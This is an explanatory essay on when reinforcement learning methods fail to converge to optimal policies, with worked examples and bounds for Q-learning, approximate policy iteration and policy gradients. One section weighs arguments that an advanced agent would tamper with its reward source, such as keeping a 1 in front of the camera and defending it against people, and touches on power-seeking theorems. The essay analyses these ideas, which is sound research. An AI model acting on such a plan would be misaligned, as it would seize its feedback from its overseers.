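Researchers had seen this behaviour long before they could explain it. Gordon described it in linear SARSA in 1996, calling it chattering, and showed in 2000 that the parameters approach a bounded region. Between those two results, Sutton listed it as an open theoretical question. He wrote that the parameters seemed to chatter near a good policy, and he thought this could be entirely satisfactory in practice. He asked what guarantees could be given about the quality of such a solution. In 2020, Young and Sutton reported experiments in which a range of value-based methods oscillated, had several fixed points, or consistently converged to the worst policy.

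In the two-state example, the policy chatters between the two worst available, which is a discouraging answer to Sutton's question. The theorem describes where the parameters can end up, but it does not guarantee that any of the resulting policies is good.

Smoother exploration removes the jumps, which is why the SARSA theorem of Melo and colleagues requires it. But reaching a fixed point does not necessarily mean a better policy. If the two-state example used a very low-temperature softmax policy instead of an ε-greedy one, the parameters would probably settle near the same border, and the agent would mix the two actions in state 2 instead of alternating between them.

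### Are random problems a fair test?

Practical tasks differ from random MDPs in ways that favour DQN. In a game or a robotics task, similar states usually have similar values, which lets a network generalise. In an MDP with random transition probabilities, states with similar inputs may have nothing else in common, so sharing parameters mostly spreads errors. Random play also scores very little in many Atari games, so almost any learning is an improvement. An arbitrary policy in a random MDP tends to keep moving through all the states and collect a middling reward, which leaves more room to get worse. DQN's scores on Atari show that it often learns something useful.

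The random problems are easier to explore, however. They have so few states and actions that the agent can try every action in every state many times, so a lack of exploration is unlikely to explain the failures.

*Control of Continuous Quantum Systems with Many Degrees of Freedom* (2022), a study of reinforcement learning for controlling physical systems, reports that repeating the same DQN experiment may produce qualitatively different performance, especially on harder tasks. This makes it difficult to know whether a run failed because the task is beyond DQN or because the settings are wrong. The study attributes these problems to non-convergence in general and does not separate oscillation from slow divergence, so it is better evidence that results vary between runs than evidence for any particular explanation.

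*Reliable Critics* (Eshwar, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) tries to restore a guarantee of improvement to policy iteration, which alternates between estimating a policy's values and switching to the greedy policy for those estimates. When the values are stored in a table, each new policy is at least as good as the last. Function approximation makes some estimates too high and others too low, so the greedy step may choose an action because its value is overestimated.

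Their method accepts an estimate f for the current policy μ only if T_μ f ≥ f for every state and action, where T_μ is the Bellman operator for μ. Because this operator preserves order, applying it repeatedly to f never lowers the values, and they converge to the true Q-function of μ. An accepted f therefore never exceeds that Q-function. Each new estimate must also be at least as high as the previous one everywhere, and the method chooses the qualifying function farthest from the previous estimate. The inequality still holds after switching to the greedy policy, because greedy actions make the result of the Bellman update at least as large as before.

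The result is a lower bound on performance that never falls, provided that the initial estimate satisfies the inequality. The policies may still get worse for a while, but not below the bound. The bound may also be low, since the function class may contain no better estimate that satisfies the inequality. To use neural networks, Eshwar and colleagues replace the strict constraints with penalties, which weakens the guarantee. In their experiments on inventory control, cart-pole and inverted pendulum tasks, the estimates still remained below the true values. In the classical control tasks, the modified DQN also did better than the ordinary one at reaching set levels of performance.

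### What do the theorems imply about an advanced agent's aims?

Convergence results also come up in a dispute about advanced AI. If training leads to the policy that maximises reward, one might expect a sufficiently well-trained agent to pursue reward itself, including by interfering with whatever supplies it. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne defended this prediction in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022).

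Cohen and Hutter explain the idea with a thought experiment in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly reports how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as reward. The agent's observations fit two hypotheses: reward equals the number on the box, or reward equals the number the camera reads. The agent can test them by putting paper with a different number between the box and the camera. The reward will match the number on the paper. From then on, the agent's best plan is to keep a 1 in front of the camera forever, and it can always use more energy to protect the camera a little better from asteroids, cosmic rays or people.

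In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen sets out six assumptions behind this conclusion:

- The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
- It does not start with an overwhelming bias towards the hypothesis that its designers prefer.
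- Experiments are cheap relative to the rewards at stake.
- Its actions are varied enough that some plan would give it lasting control over its reward.
- A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker opponent in a contest that it is possible to win.

None of these is a convergence theorem. The argument concerns an agent that already plans well, however it came to do so, and it has explicit exceptions. Cohen thinks a chess program would fail the third assumption, because "reward comes from winning" is so much simpler than a hypothesis about a computer on Earth that the second hypothesis would not be worth testing. An agent that maximizes only the next few rewards would fail the fourth, because an experiment would take up too much of that short horizon.

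The best-known objection is Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), which is mainly about policy gradient methods. Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computations preceded it. Suppose people press a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the computations the robot used to recognise rubbish and carry it to the bin. If the robot later works out that the button causes the reward, it will not necessarily want to press it, because it has not yet been rewarded for decisions aimed at getting reward. A robot that wants the rubbish gone would even have a reason not to press the button, because doing so would train it to care about something else.

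Turner argues that the convergence theorems do not apply to realistic agents "even in spirit". If they applied to people, everyone would eventually seek out a sufficiently rewarding drug on the other side of the world, because value iteration passes the value of a distant reward back to every state from which someone could reach it. Real learners do not try everything, and an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

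Cohen responds to this argument in the interview. He says that an agent that has to master one unfamiliar video game after another must find out what counts as success in each game, so it must treat some observation as evidence about its goal. Whatever that observation is, the agent can interfere with it. He also doubts that a system could obtain far more reward than any person without trying to. Turner's counterexample is evolution, which selected for reproductive success without producing people who mainly pursue it. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and learns only from what happens, while a training algorithm can use a model of the world to test a policy on situations that have not occurred.

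Later replies have narrowed the disagreement. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reports that the pseudonymous writer gwern considers reward the target of a broad range of algorithms. One reply there points out that a simple training method can produce a network that itself learns and plans, and that this inner process may optimise reward even if the outer one does not. It adds that the reverse can also happen, and that the outcome depends on the environment, the data, the amount of computation and how far training has converged. In 2025 Turner conceded that he had overlooked the effect of pretraining on text. A language model can represent the idea of reward before reinforcement learning begins, and training from human feedback may well strengthen decisions based on it. He regards the question as empirical.

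### Which premises the results affect

The Q-learning results count against any argument that an agent trained for long enough will become optimal and therefore pursue reward. In the first two-state example, the agent keeps trying every action in every state, it can represent Q⋆, and its parameters do not diverge, yet it can still end with a policy far from optimal. Turner objects that real agents cannot meet the exploration condition, but with function approximation, long training does not guarantee optimality even for agents that meet it. The examples concern value-based learning, so they do not show how often policy gradient methods fail in the same way.

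The condition that an agent can always return to every state supports Turner more directly. An agent that can break down or be switched off permanently does not meet this condition.

A similar gap affects the power-seeking theorems, a group of formal results intended to show that artificial agents are likely to seek power. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* examines how much they support the case that AI may soon threaten humanity's existence. One of the theorems, from Turner and colleagues (2021), is about optimal policies. Applying it to a trained system requires assuming that training brings the system close enough to an optimal policy for the theorem to matter, and the two-state examples show that this assumption needs separate evidence.

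Cohen's argument is much less vulnerable to this problem. It assumes a capable planner, which a run stuck on a bad policy has not produced. Developers can discard that run and keep a better one, so unreliable training makes capable agents more expensive but doesn't rule them out. The exploration condition also matters much less for an agent that plans with a learned model, because it can predict the effect of covering the camera without trying it, whereas a tabular Q-learner has to cover the camera to learn the value of doing so.

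The second assumption and the long time horizon that the argument requires are the most open to doubt on technical grounds. Cohen says ordinary progress in reinforcement learning is likely to produce agents that plan this way, unless someone deliberately designs them not to. DQN is weak evidence for that. *Control of Continuous Quantum Systems with Many Degrees of Freedom* notes that it performs poorly once γ reaches about 0.999, a horizon of about 1,000 steps. But this is a limitation of one method, and others may plan much further ahead.

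An agent that fails to reach the optimal policy can still have unsafe aims. In the thought experiment, an agent that has never covered the camera behaves the same under both hypotheses about its reward, so we cannot tell from its training record which hypothesis it would later act on.

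## How far from optimal can an approximate method end up?

Theorems on approximate value iteration and policy iteration bound how far the resulting policy's return can fall below the optimal return when the fitting error in each round is at most ε. They do not require the estimates to converge, so they also cover runs that oscillate. But the multiplier on ε grows very quickly with the planning horizon, and at common discount factors the bound is often larger than the highest return any policy could earn.

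### Acting on slightly wrong values

Suppose an estimate V̂ of the optimal values is wrong by at most ε in every state. An agent that knows the transition probabilities can look one step ahead and choose the action with the highest r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V̂(s′). The error enters only through the next state, so it changes each action's score by at most γε. A bad action may score γε too high while the best action scores γε too low, so the chosen action is worse than the best by at most 2γε. The agent can repeat this mistake at every later step, and the discounted losses add up to at most

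2γε + γ(2γε) + γ²(2γε) + … = 2γε/(1 − γ).

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, give a more general form of the bound above. For any policy π, if V̂ is within ε of π's values, the greedy policy for V̂ is worse than π by at most 2γε/(1 − γ) in every state. The earlier bound is the case where π is optimal. The result also applies when π is the current policy, where it limits how much worse the policy can get after one greedy step.

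For an estimate of Q⋆, the bound on the loss in state values is 2ε/(1 − γ), without the extra γ, because the agent chooses actions directly from the estimate instead of looking ahead. The loss in Q-values is still at most 2γε/(1 − γ), because the first action is already fixed in a Q-value and any mistake starts one step later. At γ = 0.99, the two bounds are 200ε and 198ε.

A two-state problem reaches the bound for value functions. In state B, the agent receives a reward of 0.5 per step forever. In state A, it can move to B for a reward of 0.5 or stay for a reward of 0.4802. With γ = 0.99, both states have an optimal value of 50. If the estimates are 50.01 for A and 49.99 for B, the two actions in A tie at 49.9901. If the agent breaks the tie by staying, it will stay forever and its discounted return will be 48.02. An error of 0.01 in the estimates then causes a loss of 1.98.

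### Errors that build up over many rounds

The estimate usually comes from an iterative method that makes a new error in each round. In approximate value iteration, each round applies the Bellman optimality operator and then adds an error of at most ε. The operator multiplies the existing error by at most γ, so the total error eventually falls to ε/(1 − γ) or less. Acting greedily on such an estimate can lose 2γ/(1 − γ) times that amount, so the eventual loss is at most

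2γε/(1 − γ)².

Approximate policy iteration has the same bound. Let d be the largest amount by which the current policy's values fall short of the optimal values. With exact evaluation, switching to the greedy policy reduces the shortfall to at most γd. If the evaluation is wrong by up to ε, the switch can add up to 2γε because the new policy may choose a worse action now, and up to γ × 2γε/(1 − γ) because it may do worse than the old policy on later steps. These add up to 2γε/(1 − γ). The shortfall is therefore guaranteed to shrink as long as (1 − γ)d is larger than this total, which means as long as d is above the bound of 2γε/(1 − γ)².

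With rewards from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.99, the largest possible return is 100. An error of 0.01 per round can add 1.98 to the shortfall, while the contraction is guaranteed to remove only 1% of the existing shortfall. These two effects balance at a shortfall of 198, which is the theorem's bound. No policy can fall short by more than 100, so the bound doesn't rule out any policy in this case.

| γ | Largest possible return | Bound when ε = 0.01 | ε needed for a bound of 10% of the largest return |
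|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.8 | 0.0056 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 198 | 0.0005 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 19,980 | 0.00005 |

The error must stay within 0.0005 for every state in every round, which is five parts in a million when values can reach 100. Nobody can check that a neural network meets this requirement on a large problem, let alone ensure it.

The theorem also takes ε as given, although the function class and the data determine it. In the two-state divergence example with features 1 and 2, the first fit gives the second state a value of 3.88 when its target is 1.98, an error of 1.90. The error nearly doubles in every later round. No fixed ε covers all the rounds, so the bound does not rule out divergence.

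The bound is much tighter if policy iteration settles on one policy. The final policy is greedy for an estimate of its own values, so one Bellman update could improve the policy's true values by at most 2γε. This limits the total loss to 2γε/(1 − γ), or 1.98 in the example. The possibility of oscillation therefore makes the bound 100 times larger at γ = 0.99, though a run that oscillates won't necessarily lose 100 times as much reward.

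### Is the bound too pessimistic?

*On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (Scherrer and Lesner, 2012) showed that the factor 2γ/(1 − γ)² cannot be improved without further assumptions. Its example is a chain of states numbered from 1, described here with γ = 0.99, ε = 0.0005 and rewards shifted to lie between 0 and 1. State 1 leads back to itself and gives a reward of 0.5. In every other state the agent can move one state to the left, for a reward of 0.5, or stay. Staying gives a smaller reward, and the difference rises from 0.001 in state 2 to almost 0.099 far along the chain. Moving left is always optimal, and every state has an optimal value of 50.

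Value iteration starts from these correct values. In round k, the error lowers the estimate of state k by 0.0005 and raises that of state k + 1 by the same amount. The update moves each pair of errors to the states where the next pair is added, so the errors accumulate. After many rounds, one estimate is almost 0.05 too low and its neighbour almost 0.05 too high, which is just enough to make staying in state k + 1 look as good as leaving it. If the agent breaks the tie the wrong way, it stays there forever. Its loss is 9.8 after 459 rounds and approaches the bound of 9.9.

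In practice, errors are unlikely to follow the updates along a chain for hundreds of rounds, so typical losses should be much smaller. But any better bound would require an assumption about how the errors behave.

A change in how the agent uses its results also improves the bound. After k rounds, the estimate approximates the return from following the latest greedy policy for one step, the previous one for the next step, and so on. It need not be close to the return from following the latest policy forever. Scherrer and Lesner therefore keep the last m greedy policies and cycle through them, starting with the latest. The bound becomes

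2γε/((1 − γ)(1 − γᵐ)).

In the chain, the latest policy stays in state k + 1, but the one before it moves left from there. An agent that alternates between them incurs the penalty of 0.099 once instead of at every step. With an error of 0.01 and m = 100 policies, the bound falls from 198 to 3.1. This requires storing the 100 policies or the value functions that define them, and it makes the agent's action depend on the time as well as the state. As normally used, DQN deploys a single greedy policy, so it does not get this improvement.

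### Why average errors need coverage

Regression minimises the average error over the training data, not the largest error over all states. This average can be small even when the error in a rare state is large.

The factory machine is worn on a third of days under its optimal policy. Suppose the data come from a cautious operator who runs a good machine only one day in 50 and always repairs a worn one, so the machine is worn on about 1% of days. The average error over these data can then be 0.01 even if the estimated value is exact for a good machine and off by 1.01 for a worn one. If the estimate for a worn machine is too high by that amount, running it appears to be worth 7.00 and repairing it 6.21, so the greedy policy stops repairing and incurs the same loss that the single shared weight caused earlier. If 0.01 had been the largest error, the greedy policy would have remained optimal.

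The concentrability coefficient measures this risk. It is the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the relevant policies visit a state to how often that state appears in the data. If the coefficient is C and the average absolute error over the data is e, the average under those policies is at most Ce. For root-mean-square errors, the factor is √C. For the optimal policy and the cautious operator's data, C is about 34.

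In papers from 2003 and 2007, Rémi Munos extended the iteration bounds to average errors in this way. The coefficient in his bounds has to cover more than the optimal policy. An error in an early round affects later estimates through the transitions of whichever policies are greedy in between. Because those policies aren't known in advance, the data must cover the states that any such sequence of policies could reach.

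The coefficient C is infinite if the data omit a state that one of the policies visits. If an operator repairs the machine every day, the data never include a worn machine, so they can't be used to bound the error in that state. In a continuous state space, C can be infinite even if the data cover the whole space. For example, with deterministic dynamics and a fixed starting point, a policy's state after ten steps is a single point, and a smooth data distribution gives any single point a probability of zero.

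Even when C is finite, it can be too large to be useful. Kakade and Langford describe a chain of states in which two actions move the agent left and one moves it right, towards a goal. The optimal policy is to always move right, but with 50 states, an agent that chooses actions at random takes about 10¹⁵ steps on average to reach the goal. Data from random behaviour will therefore contain almost nothing about the states near the goal, which matter most.

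### Good features are not enough

*Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2020) shows that good features may not make up for poor coverage, even though a linear function with d weights has only d unknowns. This is true even if the agent can choose where to explore.

A game of 50 moves with two options per move has 2⁵⁰ possible endings, about 10¹⁵. If exactly one ending gives a reward of 1, an agent with no further information has to try about half of the endings on average to find it.

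Each ending gets a feature vector of length 1, chosen so that the dot product of any two different vectors is at most 0.1 in absolute value. Only 50 vectors can be exactly perpendicular in 50 dimensions, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. About 14,000 dimensions are enough for all 10¹⁵ endings, and random vectors will do. If the weights equal the feature vector of the winning ending, the linear function gives that ending the value 1 and every other ending a value within 0.1 of zero. The same construction works for earlier moves, with a separate set of weights for each, so the features can represent Q⋆ with an error of at most 0.1 everywhere.

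The agent still has to search for the winning ending. A reward of zero at one ending rules out almost none of the others, because each candidate set of weights predicts roughly zero there. The agent has 14,000 unknown weights for each move, but it may need hundreds of trillions of games to learn them.

Removing the 0.1 error does not always help. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári proved in 2021 that planning can take exponentially many queries to a simulator even if Q⋆ is exactly linear, when the number of actions is very large. *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2021) shows that estimating the value of a single policy from fixed data can require a number of samples that grows exponentially with the horizon, even if the features represent every policy's Q-function exactly and the data cover every direction in feature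 space. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues showed in the same year that a stronger condition, coverage of the states themselves (a finite concentrability coefficient), still does not guarantee efficient learning from fixed data, even when the function class contains the true Q-function.

Stronger assumptions make learning efficient. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2020) gave an efficient algorithm for linear MDPs, in which the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in the features. The Bellman update of any value function is then linear too, so fitting it introduces no approximation error. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2020) allowed an error δ in representing each policy's Q-function. With a simulator that can start from any state, a moderate number of samples gives a policy whose loss is on the order of δ√d/(1 − γ)². In the 50-move game, the features are accurate to within 0.1, but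 there are so many of them that δ√d alone is about 12. The largest reward is only 1, so the bound is too loose to be useful there, and the two results are consistent.

### Conservative policy iteration

A greedy step can do damage because it changes the policy in every state at once. Kakade and Langford proposed changing it only slightly. Given a current policy π and a proposed policy π′, their conservative policy iteration uses the mixture

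π_new = (1 − α)π + απ′,

so at each step the agent follows π′ with a small probability α and otherwise follows π.

The method depends on whether the proposed policy, π′, is better than the current policy, π, on average. The advantage of an action is its Q-value under π minus the value of the state under π. The policy advantage, 𝔸, is the average advantage of the actions π′ would choose in the states π visits when started from a distribution μ. If 𝔸 is positive, a small enough step towards π′ improves the policy, even if π′ is worse than π in some states.

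How small the step must be depends on how far the mixture strays from the states in which 𝔸 was measured. Kakade and Langford multiply all values by 1 − γ, so that they lie between 0 and the largest reward R. At step t, the mixture has followed only π so far with probability (1 − α)ᵗ. In that case the state has the distribution that π would produce, and the next choice contributes α𝔸 on average over time. Otherwise the agent may be anywhere, and the contribution can fall short of this by up to 2αR. Adding up the discounted terms gives

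improvement ≥ (α/(1 − γ)) × (𝔸 − 2αR/(1 − γ)).

The gain is proportional to α and the penalty to α², because the agent has to deviate once to reach an unfamiliar state and again to lose anything there. The right-hand side is largest at

α = (1 − γ)𝔸/(4R),

where the guaranteed improvement is 𝔸²/(8R). With R = 1, γ = 0.99 and 𝔸 = 0.1, the step is 0.00025. The agent follows the new policy once in 4,000 steps, and the guaranteed gain is 0.125 on the ordinary scale of returns from 0 to 100.

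In practice the algorithm has to estimate 𝔸. Suppose its estimate is accurate to within ε/3, and a learning routine returns proposals whose policy advantage is within ε of the best available. The algorithm stops if the estimate is below 2ε/3. Otherwise the proposal's true advantage is at least ε/3, so the update improves performance by at least ε²/(72R). Since the performance measure cannot exceed R, the algorithm makes at most 72R²/ε² updates. Apart from a small probability of a bad sample, performance from μ rises with every update, and when the algorithm stops, no policy has an advantage of 2ε or more.

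The final policy may still be far from optimal. The advantages are small on average in the states it visits, but an optimal policy may spend its time elsewhere. The guarantee therefore contains another coverage ratio, C, which is the largest number of times more often that the optimal policy visits any state than the final policy does when started from μ. The remaining loss is at most 2εC/(1 − γ). Unlike the coefficient for value iteration, C involves only these two policies. Kakade and Langford recommend spreading μ widely, or using prior knowledge of where good policies go, because C may be very large if μ contains only the starting states of the actual task.

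An average regression error of 0.01, on the ordinary scale, produces proposals good enough to keep the final loss to at most 4C, compared with the bound of 198. If C is close to 1, this guarantee is useful, and it requires only the average error to be small, not the maximum. However, the method may then need up to 1.8 billion updates, each requiring many simulated trajectories. If nothing is known about C except how widely μ spreads, C can contain a further factor of 1/(1 − γ), which raises the bound to at least 400.

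Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues (2025), in *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case*, write that the guarantees of conservative policy iteration require accurate Q-values for essentially every state-action pair. That is true of versions that calculate the advantage from a fitted Q-function. But the original algorithm measures the advantage of each proposal by running trajectories from μ, so a poor fit produces a poor proposal but does not lead the algorithm to accept it. Its guarantee survives function approximation, but the algorithm needs a very large number of samples and a simulator that can restart from chosen states. PPO, a widely used policy gradient method, also limits the size of its policy changes but relies on learned value estimates.

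### A lower bound that cannot fall

*Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case*, a later version of *Reliable Critics*, presents Reliable Policy Iteration (RPI), which changes the evaluation step instead. Among the estimates that a Bellman update would not lower for any state-action pair, RPI chooses the one farthest from the previous estimate. If distance is a weighted sum of absolute differences, this estimate is also the closest of them to the true Q-function.

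The theorem holds for any closed set of functions on a finite MDP, including those that a neural network can represent, provided that the initial estimate qualifies. The estimates then rise to a limit f∞. The final greedy policy's Q-function is within

‖Bf∞ − f∞‖/(1 − γ)

of Q⋆, where B is the Bellman optimality operator and the norm takes the largest entry. If the function class is a full table, RPI becomes ordinary policy iteration and finds the optimal policy.

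This bound has one factor of 1/(1 − γ) instead of two, but the theorem does not limit the numerator. Under mild conditions, the theorem guarantees that f∞ satisfies the Bellman equation for at least one state-action pair. In a problem with 2,500 pairs, the equation could fail for the other 2,499.

The factory machine shows what this permits. Suppose one shared weight w stands for the value of both states, so that f(s,a) = r(s,a) + 0.9w. RPI starts with the optimal policy and w = 0, the highest value that meets the initial condition. A higher w fails because the policy earns nothing on the day it repairs a worn machine, and a single weight cannot reflect that the machine will be good the next day. With w = 0, running the worn machine appears to be worth 0.5 and repairing it 0, so the greedy step changes the policy to stop repairing. Under the new policy, w can rise to 5, where it stays.

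The lower bound for running a worn machine has risen from 0.5 to 5, as the theorem guarantees. But the true value of a worn machine has fallen from 6.21 to 5, and RPI will never return to the optimal policy. The final guarantee is correct but loose, because it allows a loss of up to 4.5 in Q-values when the largest actual loss is 1.09.

Eshwar and colleagues argue that such stagnation results from reliability, since it prevents harmful updates. In the machine example, however, the harmful update happens before the stagnation, which then makes it permanent.

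### The conservative variant

Conservative RPI combines this evaluation step with a partial move towards the greedy policy. To choose the step size, Eshwar and colleagues derive a lower bound on the new policy's performance that includes a term for the approximation error, Tf − f, where T is the Bellman operator for the current policy. The method uses the step size that maximises this bound, or takes a full greedy step if that size is above 1.

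They describe the result as the first per-step improvement guarantee under function approximation, but the improvement is relative to the estimate f, which may be well below the old policy's true performance. The new policy can therefore exceed f by the guaranteed amount and still be worse than the old one. Kakade and Langford's guarantee compares the true performance of the two policies, because their algorithm measures the advantage by simulation.

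The latest version of the paper adds a convergence rate. The loss falls in proportion to 1/k over k rounds until it reaches a certain level, then stays at or below that level. This result again requires a uniform error bound and a coverage condition. A qualifying estimate must be within ε of the true Q-function for every policy, everywhere, and every policy along the way must visit each state-action pair that the optimal policy uses with at least some frequency Δ. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, with rewards up to 1, the final level is 563 even for Δ = 1, the best possible value. Reducing it to 10 would require an ε of about 0.000003.

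### What the experiments found

The exact method needs the transition probabilities and must enforce its constraints for every state and action. Eshwar and colleagues could meet both requirements in two small problems. The first is an inventory task with 50 stock levels and 50 possible order sizes, in which linear functions with 75 random features represent 2,500 values. The second is a chain of 50 states with two actions, in which only two states give a reward. There, 90 features represent 100 values, so the approximation is nearly a lookup table.

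Eshwar and colleagues report the following average final returns in the October 2025 version of their paper. USPI is a later relative of conservative policy iteration, and AMPI-Q fits Bellman updates by regression and acts greedily on them.

| Method | Inventory | Chain | Chain, starting from the optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPI | 860 | 2.2 | 2.39 |
| Conservative RPI | 830 | 2.4 | 2.39 |
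| Conservative policy iteration | 850 | 0.5 | 2.38 |
| USPI | 860 | 2.2 | 2.16 |
| AMPI-Q | 660 | 2.1 | 1.79 |

In the inventory task, RPI's advantage was mainly that it learned fastest. USPI finished level with it, and conservative policy iteration was only about 1% behind. Both estimated values more accurately than RPI, but their policies were no better. AMPI-Q overestimated its values and finished well behind.

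The chain results are less reliable. Each method used whichever of ten random feature sets suited it best, and the averages exclude outliers among the 25 runs. In this version the conservative variant finished best. In the latest version RPI did, although the introduction still states that the conservative variant often finds better final policies. Differences of this size evidently depend on how one selects and averages the runs.

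The last column shows whether approximation errors made each method leave an optimal policy. RPI, its conservative variant, and conservative policy iteration stayed, while USPI and AMPI-Q drifted to worse policies. This is encouraging, but the machine example shows that RPI's theorem does not guarantee that RPI will stay at an optimal policy.

The neural-network version replaces the constraints with penalties, whose weight adjusts during training, and estimates the Bellman update from sampled transitions. Its value estimates are therefore no longer certain to be lower bounds. In tests on simulated robots with continuous states and actions, the estimates mostly stayed below the returns that the agent actually obtained, though they sometimes exceeded them by small amounts early in training. DDPG, a relative of DQN in which a second network chooses the actions, often overestimated the returns.

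Over five runs per task, the modified method and DDPG performed similarly on the simpler Swimmer and Hopper tasks. On Walker2d, the modified method averaged 320 and DDPG averaged 200, a difference much larger than the spread between runs. The gap was smaller on HalfCheetah, where the averages were 632 and 565. On Ant they were 208 and 183, but the modified method's standard deviation was 74, so five runs are too few to establish a difference.

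*Reliable Policy Iteration* (2025), a follow-up by the same group, tested the method on the cart-pole and inverted pendulum tasks, both of which consist of balancing a single pole. The experiments varied the neural network's architecture and the tasks' physical parameters, such as the pole's mass, the cart's mass and gravity. The method reached nearly optimal performance from few samples across the networks tested and more or less kept it as training continued.

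## Do policy gradient methods such as PPO reach an optimal policy?

Policy gradient methods change the policy gradually, without the greedy step that makes value-based methods switch abruptly between policies. They reach an optimal policy if they have a separate parameter for every state-action pair, exact gradients and starting states that cover the state space, though this can take impractically long. For the usual form of proximal policy optimisation (PPO) with a neural network, the proofs show at most that the gradient becomes fairly small, which can also happen at a poor policy.

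### The policy gradient theorem

Let J(θ) be the expected discounted return of a policy π with parameters θ when the first state comes from a starting distribution ρ. Changing θ changes both the agent's actions and the states it reaches later. The second effect looks hard to differentiate because it depends on unknown transition probabilities.

The policy gradient theorem, which Sutton and colleagues published in 1999, removes this difficulty. The value of a state is V(s) = Σ π(a|s) Q(s,a). Its derivative has one part that contains ∇π(a|s) Q(s,a) and another that contains the derivative of Q, which is γ times the average derivative of V at the next state. Substituting the same formula for each later state leaves only parts of the first kind. Since ∇π = π ∇log π, they add up to an average over the policy's own experience:

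∇J(θ) = E[ Σ γᵗ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) A(sₜ,aₜ) ], with the sum running over time steps t.

A is the advantage, Q − V. Subtracting V does not change the average, because the action probabilities always sum to 1, but it makes estimates less noisy. An agent can estimate the expression from recorded actions and rewards. Actor-critic methods learn both a policy (the actor) and an estimate of V (the critic).

Suppose the factory operator starts by choosing each action with probability 50% and has a softmax policy with a separate parameter for each action in each state, so that π(a|s) is proportional to exp θ(s,a). Running a good machine has an advantage of 0.43, so the gradient makes it more likely. The optimal policy repairs a worn machine, but repairing it has an advantage of −0.10 at first because this operator spends half of a good machine's days on needless repairs. Repairing a worn machine becomes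 the better action only when the probability of running a good one exceeds 74%. If each run starts with a good machine, gradient ascent in small steps first lowers the probability of repairing a worn one from 50% to about 48%, then raises it towards 100%.

### Why there may be no bad local optima

J is not a concave function of the action probabilities. Suppose every run starts with a worn machine. An operator who always runs a worn machine and always repairs a good one gets a return of 5, and the optimal policy gets 6.21. The policy halfway between them is the coin toss, which gets 3.95, less than either. Without concavity, the standard argument that gradient ascent cannot get stuck at a worse policy does not apply.

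With a full table, an inequality called gradient domination prevents this if the starting distribution covers the states. Let d_π(s) be the discounted share of its time that π spends in state s, and let d⋆ be the same for an optimal policy π⋆. The gap between the two policies is

J(π⋆) − J(π) = (1/(1 − γ)) Σ d⋆(s) Σ π⋆(a|s) A(s,a),

where A is the advantage under π. In each state, the sum over actions is at most the largest advantage, which is never negative. Replacing d⋆ with d_π therefore costs at most a factor equal to the largest ratio between them. With d_π in place, the expression is the rate at which J rises when π starts to move towards the policy that takes the highest-advantage action in every state. Since π spends at least a share (1 − γ)ρ(s) of its time in state s, this gives

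J(π⋆) − J(π) ≤ (D/(1 − γ)) × max ⟨∇J(π), π′ − π⟩,

where the gradient is with respect to the action probabilities, the maximum is over all policies π′, and D is the largest value of d⋆(s)/ρ(s). If no direction leads uphill, the right-hand side is zero and π is optimal.

The inequality is useless if D is infinite. D is 1.31 if half of the runs start with a good machine and half with a worn one, but it is infinite if every run starts with a worn machine. In that case, policy gradient cannot improve the operator who gets 5. Repairing a worn machine would not increase the operator's return, because this operator would then keep repairing the good one forever. Changing how the operator treats good machines would have no effect, because this operator never sees one. Once some runs start with a good machine, following the gradient makes the operator more likely to run it, and repairs then become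 worthwhile.

For a softmax policy, the derivative of the expected return with respect to θ(s,a) is d_π(s) π(a|s) A(s,a)/(1 − γ). Softmax probabilities are always positive, so if d_π(s) is also positive in every state, the gradient is zero only when every advantage is zero, which makes the policy optimal. Usually some actions are worse than others, so no finite parameters make the gradient zero, and the parameters grow without limit as the policy approaches an optimal one. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues proved that exact gradient ascent converges in this way. Mei and colleagues showed in 2020 that the gap from the optimal return after k updates is at most a constant divided by k.

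### Why it can take exponentially long

That constant depends on the lowest probability an optimal action reaches during training. The derivative contains the factor π(a|s), so an action that has become rare recovers slowly. In a problem with one state and two actions that earn 1 and 0, gradient ascent with a step size of 1 takes about 56 updates to raise the better action's probability from 1% to 50%. Starting from one in a million takes about 500,000 updates.

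Li and colleagues used this in 2021 to construct problems with at most three actions per state in which the number of updates grows doubly exponentially with 1/(1 − γ). This happens even with exact gradients, a uniform initial policy, and a starting distribution that covers the states. Each state's best action looks bad until the agent has learned what to do in other states, just as repairing does for the coin-tossing operator. Until then, the probability of choosing that action falls, and the delays compound from state to state.

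The natural policy gradient, which Kakade introduced in 2001, measures the size of a step by how much the action probabilities change instead of how much θ changes. For a softmax table, its update is simply

θ(s,a) ← θ(s,a) + α Q(s,a).

The update no longer contains the factor π(a|s). In the one-state problem, the probability of the better action now reaches 50% in 5 updates if it starts at 1%, and in 14 if it starts at one in a million.

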